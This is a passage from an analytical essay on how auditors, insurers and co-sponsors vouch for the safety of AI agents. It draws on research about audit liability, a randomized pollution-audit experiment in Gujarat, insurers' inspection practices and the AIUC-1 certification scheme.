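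Evidence from China suggests the opposite. Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, studied 5,007 audits of listed companies between 2000 and 2004, when some Chinese audit firms had unlimited liability and others were limited companies. Auditors with unlimited liability were more likely to issue modified opinions. Firms issued fewer modified opinions after becoming limited companies, so differences between the two groups' clients are less likely to explain the result. A study of the same market and years, *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010), found that fraud was more likely among clients of limited companies.

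Lennox and Li suggest that the British and Chinese results differ because the two reforms protected different people. A British LLP protects every partner except the negligent one, whereas a Chinese limited company protected that partner too. In the example above, this is the difference between an expected loss of $700,000 and one of $400,000. The results are therefore compatible if liability works mainly through its effect on the person who signs. Lennox and Li also suggest that courts and regulators gave auditors other reasons to be careful, and that these were stronger in Britain than in China.

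A later Chinese reform, starting in 2010, made audit firms change from limited companies to LLPs, which removed the cap on a negligent auditor's liability (He, Pan and Tian, 2016, *Legal liability, Government intervention, and auditor behavior*). In *Does the transformation of accounting firms' organizational form improve audit quality?*, Wang and Dou (2015) found that clients' discretionary (abnormal) accruals became smaller after the change. This fits the idea that exposing the signer to liability matters, although accruals are only an indirect measure of audit quality.

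It would therefore help to know who signs an AI validator's report and what that person would lose if it were wrong, as well as how much capital the firm has.

### Whether fees for other work buy leniency

After Enron collapsed, many people blamed consulting fees for making auditors more dependent on their clients. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect and discipline audit firms. The Act did not stop companies from paying their own auditors.

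The evidence available at the time did not clearly support the restriction. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied *going-concern opinions*, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor whose fees had compromised its independence should issue fewer of them. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to please clients.

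Going-concern opinions are a narrow test, because the issue arises only when a company is visibly in trouble. Enron looked healthy for years while it was misleading investors. A later study by Biswas, Griffin and Lont also reached a different result. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* used a method designed to reduce measurement error, and found that higher fees for other services went with fewer going-concern opinions around 2002. It also found that higher fees went with more *restatements*, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. Fees for other work probably did influence some auditors, but the size of the effect depends on the years and the measure.

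### An experiment that changed who hired the auditor

All these studies compare auditors hired by their own clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and reported to the regulator.

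The regulator could already withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and it could fine a polluting factory or cut off its water and electricity. But factories chose their auditors, and many apparently paid for a favourable report. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, often less than the cost of taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

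The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per factory | About 24,000 rupees on average, negotiated | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
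| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | An unannounced visit for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they made similar visits to some factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

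Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that the factory met the limit in about 29% of readings.

The new rules cut false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since suspiciously many readings were still just below the limit.

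About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than factories under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The decline was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. A few extremely polluted sites under the old rules account for part of the difference, and when the researchers limited their influence, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings that met the standard did not rise significantly.

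The dirtiest factories had the strongest reason to reduce pollution. The regulator rarely threatened a factory with closure or cut off its power for a slight violation, but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution where factories expected the regulator to act on them. Similarly, an honest report on an unsafe AI agent would do little for safety if customers bought the agent anyway and no regulator intervened.

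### What made the auditors honest

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Higher fees without re-checks might only have given auditors more money for the same false reports.

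The reward for accuracy began a year later than the rest of the new rules. Reported pollution at factories under those rules had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the reward started. This suggests that the reward made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The auditors posted no bond and insured nobody. The highest and lowest pay differed by 17,500 rupees ($350) per factory. By the paper's estimates, an auditor could save about 26,000 rupees by inventing readings instead of taking them, so the pay gap alone was too small to make honest work profitable. The auditors also risked losing future work under the scheme and perhaps their certificates.

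The separating condition helps explain why small penalties could be enough. An honest auditor could lose a client's fee under the old rules, but the new rules removed that temptation to fake readings by making the fee independent of whether the report was favourable. The chance of discovery also rose sharply. With a 20% chance of a re-check each time, an auditor who faked ten sets of readings had an 89% chance of facing at least one. Re-checks could expose false readings without anyone having to wait for the pollution to cause harm and then trace it back to the auditor.

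Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost society $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. But they warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might begin to collude with the auditors. They suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. Auditors of frontier AI developers would probably need that time too, and with so few qualified auditors, a random draw might often pick one that already worked for the developer.

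In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. *Financial Statements Insurance* proposes a market in which insurers would hire the auditors instead.

Even where AI developers hire their own auditors, as under the White House accord, a regulator could copy the re-checks by having a second team repeat a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of an agent. This would probably catch an auditor who had invented or softened the results, but it would be much less useful against rare failures. At the leak rate assumed earlier for the retailer's agent, two teams that each held 300 trial conversations would have about a 94% chance of seeing no leak, and both could then honestly report that they had found nothing.

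## Bearing the loss: when insurers check and when they do not

Unlike an auditor, an insurer must pay for a covered loss even if it did nothing wrong, so it seems to have a better reason than any other validator to find out whether a client is safe. Insurers of steam boilers have sent out inspectors since the 1860s. Insurers of company directors also face very large claims, yet they have done little to monitor their clients.

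### From paying for harm to checking for it

The case for trusting an insurer's judgement depends on several steps, each of which can fail. The insurer pays for harm, so it gains by measuring the risk of harm, which it does by inspecting its clients. It then turns dangerous clients away or charges them more. If these steps hold, anyone who learns that a company has insurance can infer that the company is reasonably safe.

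A liability insurer pays only for harm its client is legally responsible for. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on a draft Californian report on frontier AI and warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If customers can't prove that the retailer's agent leaked their records, neither its maker nor the insurer pays. The insurer can also reduce its losses by helping the client win lawsuits instead of preventing harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout cites research on insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. These insurers' advice dealt mostly with avoiding lawsuits and much less with treating staff fairly.

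Trout works for AIUC, which certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, so Trout has an interest in how much people trust insurers. The paper states that AIUC did not fund the research. Trout had also consulted for the company, according to an article Trout wrote with AIUC's founders, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

An insurer can make money without knowing which of its clients are dangerous. Suppose it covers 100 makers of AI agents. Eighty are careful and average $50,000 a year each in claims, and the other 20 average $300,000. The average across all 100 is $100,000, so if the insurer charges everyone $150,000 a year, it covers its claims and has a third of its premium income left for expenses and profit.

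This works until a rival learns to recognise the careful makers and offers them the same cover for $75,000. The first insurer is then left with 20 dangerous clients, who pay it $3 million a year and cost it $6 million. Fear of a better-informed rival is a strong reason to measure risk. If no rival inspects, an insurer has much less reason to do so. Careful makers might still drop their insurance because it is poor value, but they can't easily do that if their customers insist on it.

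Inspection also has to pay for itself. Suppose an inspection costs $40,000 and leads to repairs that cut a client's expected losses by a fifth. If those losses were $100,000 a year, the insurer saves $20,000 a year and needs two years to recover its money. But after one year, a rival that paid nothing for the inspection can see the repairs and offer the client a lower price. If the expected losses were $2 million a year, the insurer saves $400,000 in the first year and recovers its money well before a rival can undercut it.

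Insurers often accept the answers on an application form as true and investigate them only if the client makes a claim, according to a Cato Institute article on how insurers regulate. If the client lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This is much cheaper than checking the answers up front, and it gives applicants a reason to be honest. But the maker of an agent could then hold a valid-looking policy for years although nobody had confirmed that the agent's safeguards existed.

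Finally, an insurer may accept clients in order to learn about a risk it doesn't yet understand. According to Trout, insurers often enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover, doing little modelling and waiting for the claims to come in. Some even charge too little at first, because more clients bring more data. A policy sold on those terms is weak evidence that the insurer has judged the risk to be acceptable.

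### Whether insurance makes people safer

Lawyers have long had mixed feelings about liability insurance. As Abraham notes in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, it helps ensure that victims get paid, but it may make policyholders less careful.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers already replace or supplement some of the government's work in setting and enforcing safety standards, and sometimes do it better. Unlike government inspectors, insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk and misprice a policy. They also have claims records from thousands of clients, so they often know better than a client which precautions are worth the cost.

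One of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so individual owners buy it less often than would be best for everyone. An insurer with many clients in one area gains from this wider deterrence, and insurers have often given discounts of about 20% to owners who install the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue also describe pollution insurers that send engineers to examine landfills. They concede that what is profitable for an insurer is not always good for society.

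Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that these hopes were too high. They object mainly that an insurer's effect on risk should be measured against the risk without insurance. Suppose an uninsured maker has a 4% chance of a serious leak each year. Once insured, it becomes careless, and the chance rises to 6%. The insurer then demands better safeguards, which lower the chance to 5%. A leak is still more likely than if the maker had never bought insurance, so they would call this damage control. They would call it regulation only if the insurer brought the chance below 4%.

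Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, are more pessimistic still. They point out that insurers as a group can profit from a dangerous world, because nobody buys cover against a risk that has disappeared. A single insurer can win customers by making them safer and cheaper to cover, but if every insurer did this, the industry might lose business. Scholars disagree about whether insurers ever act on this collective incentive.

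The debate is about whether insurance reduces harm, not whether others can learn from an insurer's decisions. In the example, the insurer leaves its clients worse than they would have been without insurance. But if it refuses makers with a 10% chance of a leak, a retailer still learns something useful from knowing that a maker is insured. An insurer could also prevent many leaks by making every client install the same excellent safeguard, but a retailer could not then use its policies to tell one client from another.

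### Boilers, wiring, cars and fuel tanks

Steam boilers exploded often in the 19th century. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the following year and sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and told owners what to repair.

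Boilers suited inspection by insurers because a trained inspector could see many of the faults that led to explosions, and one explosion could cost the insurer far more than many inspections. Boilers became much safer, but better steel and engineering codes also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

Fire insurers faced a similar problem when buildings began to use electricity. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill, who had come to Chicago to examine wiring at the world's fair, opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, counts insurers' funding of electrical standards and certification among the industry's successes.

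Although the laboratory did not insure the products it tested, its backers paid for fires, so they had good reason to want it to fail dangerous products. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, which made the laboratory dependent on the companies it judged. But insurers and building inspectors still looked for its mark. If it had begun to pass dangerous products, they could have stopped trusting the mark, and manufacturers would have had less reason to pay for it. Rating agencies lacked a comparable check during the mortgage boom because many investors who relied on them did not notice that standards had slipped.

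American car insurers go further by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. A carmaker can't suppress a poor rating by refusing to pay for it. The institute's own research found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who buy those cars, but it suggests the ratings measure real differences in safety.

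An insurer that tested cars alone would bear the full cost, while its competitors could use the results for free. Joint funding solves this problem. The institute doesn't pay when a highly rated car protects its driver badly. Its funders pay for injuries, but one wrong rating would cost each of them very little. They support the institute because accurate ratings reduce injuries over many years and models.

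Trout also says that insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws contributed too, and Trout does not estimate the insurers' share.

The clearest measurement comes from underground fuel tanks. American law requires tank owners to show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up public funds to cover this, which usually charged owners without regard to how likely their tanks were to leak. Michigan closed its fund to new leaks in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old and badly protected tanks.

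In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used fourteen years of records from individual sites to estimate that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. By their estimate, it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage, or about $130,000 per leak. Owners responded to the new prices by closing or replacing the tanks most likely to leak.

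This doesn't fully answer Abraham and Schwarcz, because the comparison is between two ways of covering the same loss. It shows that owners take more care when the price depends on the risk than when it doesn't, but not that they take more care than they would with no cover at all. The insurers also had an easy task, because a tank's age and construction predict leaks well and are easy to report on a form. The maker of an AI agent can't describe the agent's risk so simply.

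### Directors' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's managers, for example over misleading accounts. The insurer should therefore want to know how honestly the company is run. Baker and Griffith (2010) tested this expectation in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* by interviewing underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in the business.

They found that insurers studied companies before quoting a price, and even tried to judge their culture and their managers' character. After selling the policy, however, insurers rarely monitored the company or pressed it to change. They also did little to control the cost of defending lawsuits.

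Baker and Griffith traced this to the managers, who choose the insurance policy that shareholders pay for. Managers have little wish to hire an overseer, even one who would be good for shareholders, so an insurer that insisted on watching closely would probably lose the client to one that did not.

The problem is worse because large companies usually buy this insurance in layers from several insurers. Suppose ten insurers each carry $10 million of a $100 million programme, and that close monitoring would cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of a claim for the full amount by one percentage point. An insurer that did the monitoring would, on average, save itself $100,000 and save the other nine $900,000 in total. The group would save five times what the monitoring cost, but no single insurer would pay for it.

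### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to find out which defences worked and reward clients for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers failed to do this.

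Most insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of testing clients' systems. They asked, for instance, whether a company encrypted its data or required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. A company that had forgotten to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts could still truthfully answer yes. Most insurers then set the price by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect little or no discount.

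Competition helped keep the checks light. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers knew of more accurate methods but kept using questionnaires because they did not want to upset clients. Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because people suing the client could use that information.

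Claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, and doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Even so, cyber insurance has generally been profitable. Trout's 2025 paper reports that American insurers' cyber claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. The insurers had charged enough in total, though they could not reliably tell secure clients from insecure ones. Limits and exclusions in their policies also kept claims down.

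Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously from outside, and they have broadly agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, adds examples of insurers rejecting applicants. Allianz refused to cover a financial company because its networks were poorly protected, and an airport failed to get cover partly because staff could log in remotely without multi-factor authentication.

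These refusals are better evidence than the surveys the association cites. In one, by the security company Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested more in their defences in order to apply for insurance. But Sophos sells such defences, and its survey measured spending rather than attacks. The association also acknowledges that discounts can be too small to matter. A company won't spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000.

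Knowing that an insurer had refused an applicant would be very useful to the people who trust that applicant with their data. But the association doesn't name the financial company or the airport, and their customers had no obvious way to find out about the refusals.

Premiums can also mislead. Maria Long, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Resilience, told Insurance Business in *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* that "premiums are dropping, but not because the risk landscape is improving". Insurers had more capital than they could easily use and were competing for customers. A company that cited its falling premium as proof of better security could have been benefiting only from this competition.

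### Why some insurers check more than others

Trout's 2025 paper offers a framework for explaining these differences. It starts with the client's incentives, because an insurer can help only if the client would otherwise take too little care. For example, a *judgment-proof* company, one that could not pay for all the harm it might cause, has little reason to prevent the part it could not pay for. Whether the insurer then does help depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

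**Policyholder.** Insurers make more effort with large businesses than with consumers, because each inspection protects more money and a business can supply better information. Technology can make small clients worth monitoring too. Trout cites a study of American drivers who were offered a possible discount for letting their insurer track their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to agree, and those who agreed became 30% safer. The insurer could therefore learn something about a driver's risk from whether they agreed, even before collecting any data. The directors' case suggests that it also matters who within the client buys the policy.

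Insurers check more carefully when a single claim could cause them a large loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention. The $5 million policy on the retailer's agent is a twentieth of that size. Insurers do worse with harm that appears slowly. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to change the behaviour that led to them. Insurers also struggle when technology or attackers change so fast that last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

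Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. In some, companies that had insurance against small, frequent pollution polluted more. But insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

Specialist insurers tend to do better than general insurers because they can afford to employ experts in one field, as nuclear insurers do. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can be effective. Trout also favours mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's carelessness, so they have a reason to monitor one another.

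Competition can lead insurers to check more or to check less. In the example of the 100 makers, a rival that could recognise careful makers forced the first insurer to measure risk. In cyber insurance, insurers competed partly by asking fewer questions. Competition can also discourage prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, and Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

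The table applies these factors to the four kinds of insurance.

| Insurance | Policyholder | Risk | Insurer | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Businesses with expensive equipment | Sudden and costly, with faults an inspector can often see | A specialist with its own engineers | Inspection is part of what clients buy |
| Fuel tanks | Owners of filling stations and other sites | Age and construction predict leaks | Private insurers in place of a public fund | Owners must show they can pay for a cleanup |
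| Directors | Managers spending shareholders' money | Misconduct that managers can hide | Several insurers, each with a slice | Clients can choose a less demanding insurer |
| Cyber | Companies of every size | Attackers change their methods | Mostly general insurers, with some specialists | Brokers and clients resist intrusive checks |

No single factor decides whether insurers check. Many fuel-tank owners are small businesses, which insurers often neglect, but their risk was so easy to measure that their size hardly mattered. Directors' insurers cover large companies and can face enormous claims, but their clients did not want to be monitored.

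Insurance for AI agents resembles cyber insurance in most of these respects. The technology changes quickly, there are few past claims to learn from, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press for light assessments again. Trout stresses one advantage of AI, which is that an insurer can attack a working system with hostile prompts at little cost and see how it responds. Nobody can safely do the same to a nuclear reactor. Rare leaks would still be hard to detect this way. Insurers have also not settled on one approach to AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they expressly cover some AI losses and exclude others.

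### Pricing a risk, reducing it and telling the public

An insurer can price a risk, reduce it or tell the public about it. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers act like regulators. They choose their clients, charge more for higher risks, write conditions into their policies, handle claims, advise clients on preventing losses, support research and education, and deal with government regulators. Most of these activities help the insurer measure its risk or keep its losses down. Research and education can reach the public, but they usually deal with hazards in general rather than a particular client's safety.

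An insurer's judgment of a risk is an endorsement only if the insurer tells the public. A fuel-tank insurer can price and reduce a risk very well without doing so. People who live beside a filling station are safer if a high premium leads the owner to replace an old tank, but they can't see the premium and don't know whether the tank is safe.

An insurer's private decision becomes an endorsement when the client shows it to someone else. The maker of an AI agent might give a retailer a certificate of insurance, which typically states the insurer's name, the type of cover and how much the insurer will pay. It doesn't normally state the premium, so the retailer can't use the price to tell a risky maker from a safe one.

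Outsiders can learn about a company's governance from its premiums if they can see them. Core (2000), in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, studied Canadian companies, which had to disclose their premiums, and found that premiums were higher where other measures suggested poor governance. Directors' insurers may therefore have been fairly good at judging companies, even though they did little to improve them. In the United States, most companies did not have to publish their premiums, so investors could not use that judgement.

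Insurers have reason to keep their findings and refusals private, because a rival could use the findings to win the best clients, and companies might avoid an insurer that announced whom it had refused. The retailer can still ask the maker what premium it pays, what the policy excludes and whether another insurer has turned it down, and can ask to see any inspection report. A careful maker would have reason to agree, since the answers would set it apart from careless makers with the same certificate.

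Boiler insurance shows that an insurer's findings can become public. In many American states, insurers' inspectors carry out legally required boiler inspections, and the state issues operating certificates based on their reports. A worker who sees the certificate relies on the judgement of a company that would have to pay for damage if the boiler exploded. But that company might not pay for the worker's injuries, because employers often insure those separately.

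## Co-sponsorship: validators with a stake in the claim's success

A validator can have a financial stake in a developer without insuring it or charging it a fee. It may invest in the developer, do business with it (for example, by selling it computing power), help write the standard its product has to meet, or fund research that recommends such standards. *Co-sponsorship* is a stake of this kind in the success of what the validator endorses.

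A co-sponsor profits when customers trust the product, whether or not they are right to. People often find such a stake reassuring because they assume nobody would put money into a product they thought dangerous, but it matters whether the validator gains whenever people believe the claim or only when the claim is true.

### The test of direction

Suppose an investor owns 10% of the company that makes the retailer's agent and tells customers that the agent is safe. The customers believe this, new contracts raise the company's value from $20 million to $22 million, and the investor gains $200,000. But the agent is unsafe, with a 10% chance of causing a serious leak. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the victims can make the company pay.

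A leak would cost the victims $80 million. The company can't pay that much, so it would close, and the investor would lose a stake worth $2.2 million. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the investor's expected loss is $110,000, and an investor who cares only about money would endorse the claim. If shareholders had to cover the full $80 million, this investor's share would be $8 million and the expected loss $400,000, so the investor would not endorse it. Investors lose from an accident only to the extent that the developer pays for it, and here other people bear $58 million of the harm.

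The developer's own insurance further reduces the investor's loss. In the $8 million leak described earlier, the insurer paid $5 million and the developer paid $3 million. The investor's share of that $3 million is $300,000, which is an expected loss of $15,000 given the 5% chance.

A bigger stake doesn't solve the problem. Write s for the investor's share, V for the value the endorsement adds to the company, and C for what the company would pay after a failure. With p and q as before, the investor endorses when

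s·V > s·p·q·C

The share s is on both sides and cancels out, so a 1% owner and a 50% owner make the same choice. The company would also make that choice, so the investor's endorsement adds little to the company's own claim unless the investor knows something more. In Leland and Pyle's theory, an entrepreneur who keeps a large share of a project signals that it should be profitable. But an agent can be profitable and still unsafe if other people bear most of the harm.

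The table applies the test to four kinds of validator.

| Validator | What it gains when people believe the claim | What it loses if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Investor in the developer | A higher share price, which it can collect by selling | Its share of what the developer pays, up to the value of its stake |
| Cloud partner | More sales of computing power as customers use the product | Some future sales, and its stake if it is also an investor |
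| Joint author of the standard | Wider use of the standard, and any fees or influence that follow | Some reputation, if people blame the standard |
| Insurer | A premium from a client who needs cover to win customers | Every covered claim, after reinsurance |

Only the insurer has to pay for harm to outsiders, and only up to the policy limit. Organizations that write a standard together can have very different stakes in it. A bank that helps write a standard for AI agents and then buys agents certified under it will suffer if the standard is too weak. A software company that helps write the standard and then applies for certification gains if its own product can meet the standard easily.

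### Banks that sold their borrowers' bonds

Some of the best evidence on whether a stake helps or harms comes from American banks in the 1920s. Many commercial banks lent to companies and also sold those companies' bonds and shares to the public. A bank that discovered a borrower was in trouble could sell the public a new issue of the borrower's bonds and have the borrower use the proceeds to repay the bank's loan. Investors would then bear the loss. Fear of this abuse was one reason Congress separated the two businesses in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933.

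However, a bank that had lent to a company had seen its accounts and payment history, so it also knew more about the company than other sellers did. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) tested which effect was stronger. It paired securities sold by banks' affiliates with similar securities sold by independent investment banks, and checked how many defaulted in the following years, which included the Depression. The affiliates' securities defaulted less often.

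*Commercial Banks in Investment Banking* (Puri 1996) found that investors paid higher prices for securities issued between 1927 and 1929, accepting lower yields, when a commercial bank was the seller. They evidently thought the banks' knowledge outweighed the conflict of interest, and the default record suggests they were right.

Kroszner and Rajan argue that investors knew about the conflict and would have paid less for any security that looked like a disguised bad loan, so the banks had to offer good ones. Their 1997 paper, *Organization Structure and Credibility*, supports this by comparing banks that sold securities through an internal department with banks that used a separate company with its own capital. The internal departments sold securities that seemed to be of higher quality, but got lower prices for them. Investors apparently trusted a seller less when it was part of the lending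 bank, and over time banks moved towards separate companies.

*Conflict of Interest in the Issuance of Public Securities* (Gompers and Lerner, 1999) compares companies taken public by investment banks whose venture capital arms already owned shares in them with companies whose banks owned none. The companies whose banks owned shares performed at least as well after going public. Investors had still demanded a larger discount on their shares at the sale, and the banks with stakes had tended to choose companies that were easier for outsiders to judge.

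Stock analysts have a worse record. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that when a bank had recently taken a company public, its analysts' "buy" recommendations did worse than those of analysts at other firms. Investors did not fully allow for the bias. The bank's stake favored a positive report, which helps explain the difference. The bank had already collected its fee for the sale, and a glowing report helped it win more business, while investors who followed the advice bore the loss.

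These studies measure average performance, and similar-looking securities may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. Even so, they show that co-sponsorship need not make an endorsement worthless. The banks' buyers had two advantages that the retailer lacks. They knew about the seller's interest and could pay less because of it, and everyone could see that a bond had failed when it missed a payment.

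### How AIUC's business fits together

AIUC has taken on several of these roles at once. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, revises it every quarter, and accredits the firms that audit against it. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the others. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls for the same certificate.

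Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process that the maker of the retailer's agent would go through, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps between the maker's safeguards and the standard, then helps the maker close them by rewriting policies or adding technical safeguards. Next, AIUC tests the agent with hostile prompts. Finally, the outside auditor reviews the evidence and reports to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

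Schellman stresses that it only assesses and does not advise. Assessment and advice are less clearly separated at AIUC, which tests safeguards it may have helped to design. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, gave a nearly identical situation as an example of a conflict of interest when criticising the White House accord.

AIUC also arranges the insurance. In its launch statement, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), it promises better terms to agents that do well in the audit. In August 2026 the coding platform Lovable obtained a certificate that came with underwriting from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

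The company that builds an AI agent pays AIUC an annual fee ranging from five figures to six, according to AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Kvist said that first-round tests sometimes find failure rates of up to 25% on certain kinds of attack, and that these rates often fall by 90% after the company adds safeguards. That would cut a 25% failure rate to 2.5%, a real gain for customers if it lasts.

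The improvement may be smaller against attackers who do not follow AIUC's tests. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, cited research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist agreed that there was no clear point at which to stop testing, and said that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter. How thoroughly to test is therefore partly a commercial judgement, which AIUC makes for paying clients.

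### The dispute over its independence

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, gives reasons for caution in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Independent bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls. AIUC-1's authority, by contrast, comes from AIUC itself. The agent's maker also picks its own auditor and decides what counts as the "agent", because the standard doesn't define the term. Auditors want repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged trust in SOC 2.

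Zeltser's biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with the rating agencies that issuers paid before 2008.

Some of these concerns are less serious than others. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a maker that shops for a lenient auditor can get an easier review of its documents but not weaker attacks on its agent. One company that sees test results, safeguards and insurance claims may also judge agents better than three companies that each see one of them, as the lending banks seem to have judged bonds better. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, quotes the consultant Mike Kim, who says "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity".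 This overstates AIUC's exposure, because a licensed insurer pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner.

Labenz asked the founders about the comparison with rating agencies. Kvist answered that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent whose pay would depend on its partner insurers' profits, so it would earn much less or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC, which would put it out of business. Labenz told listeners that he had invested in the company.

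### Testing the founders' reply

The reply has two parts, a loss of pay and a loss of partners. How much the loss of pay matters depends on contract details that the founders did not give. Dattani's description suggests that AIUC could lose all of its insurance income, but by Mindgard's account, at most part of the commission depends on losses. Neither arrangement affects the certification fee.

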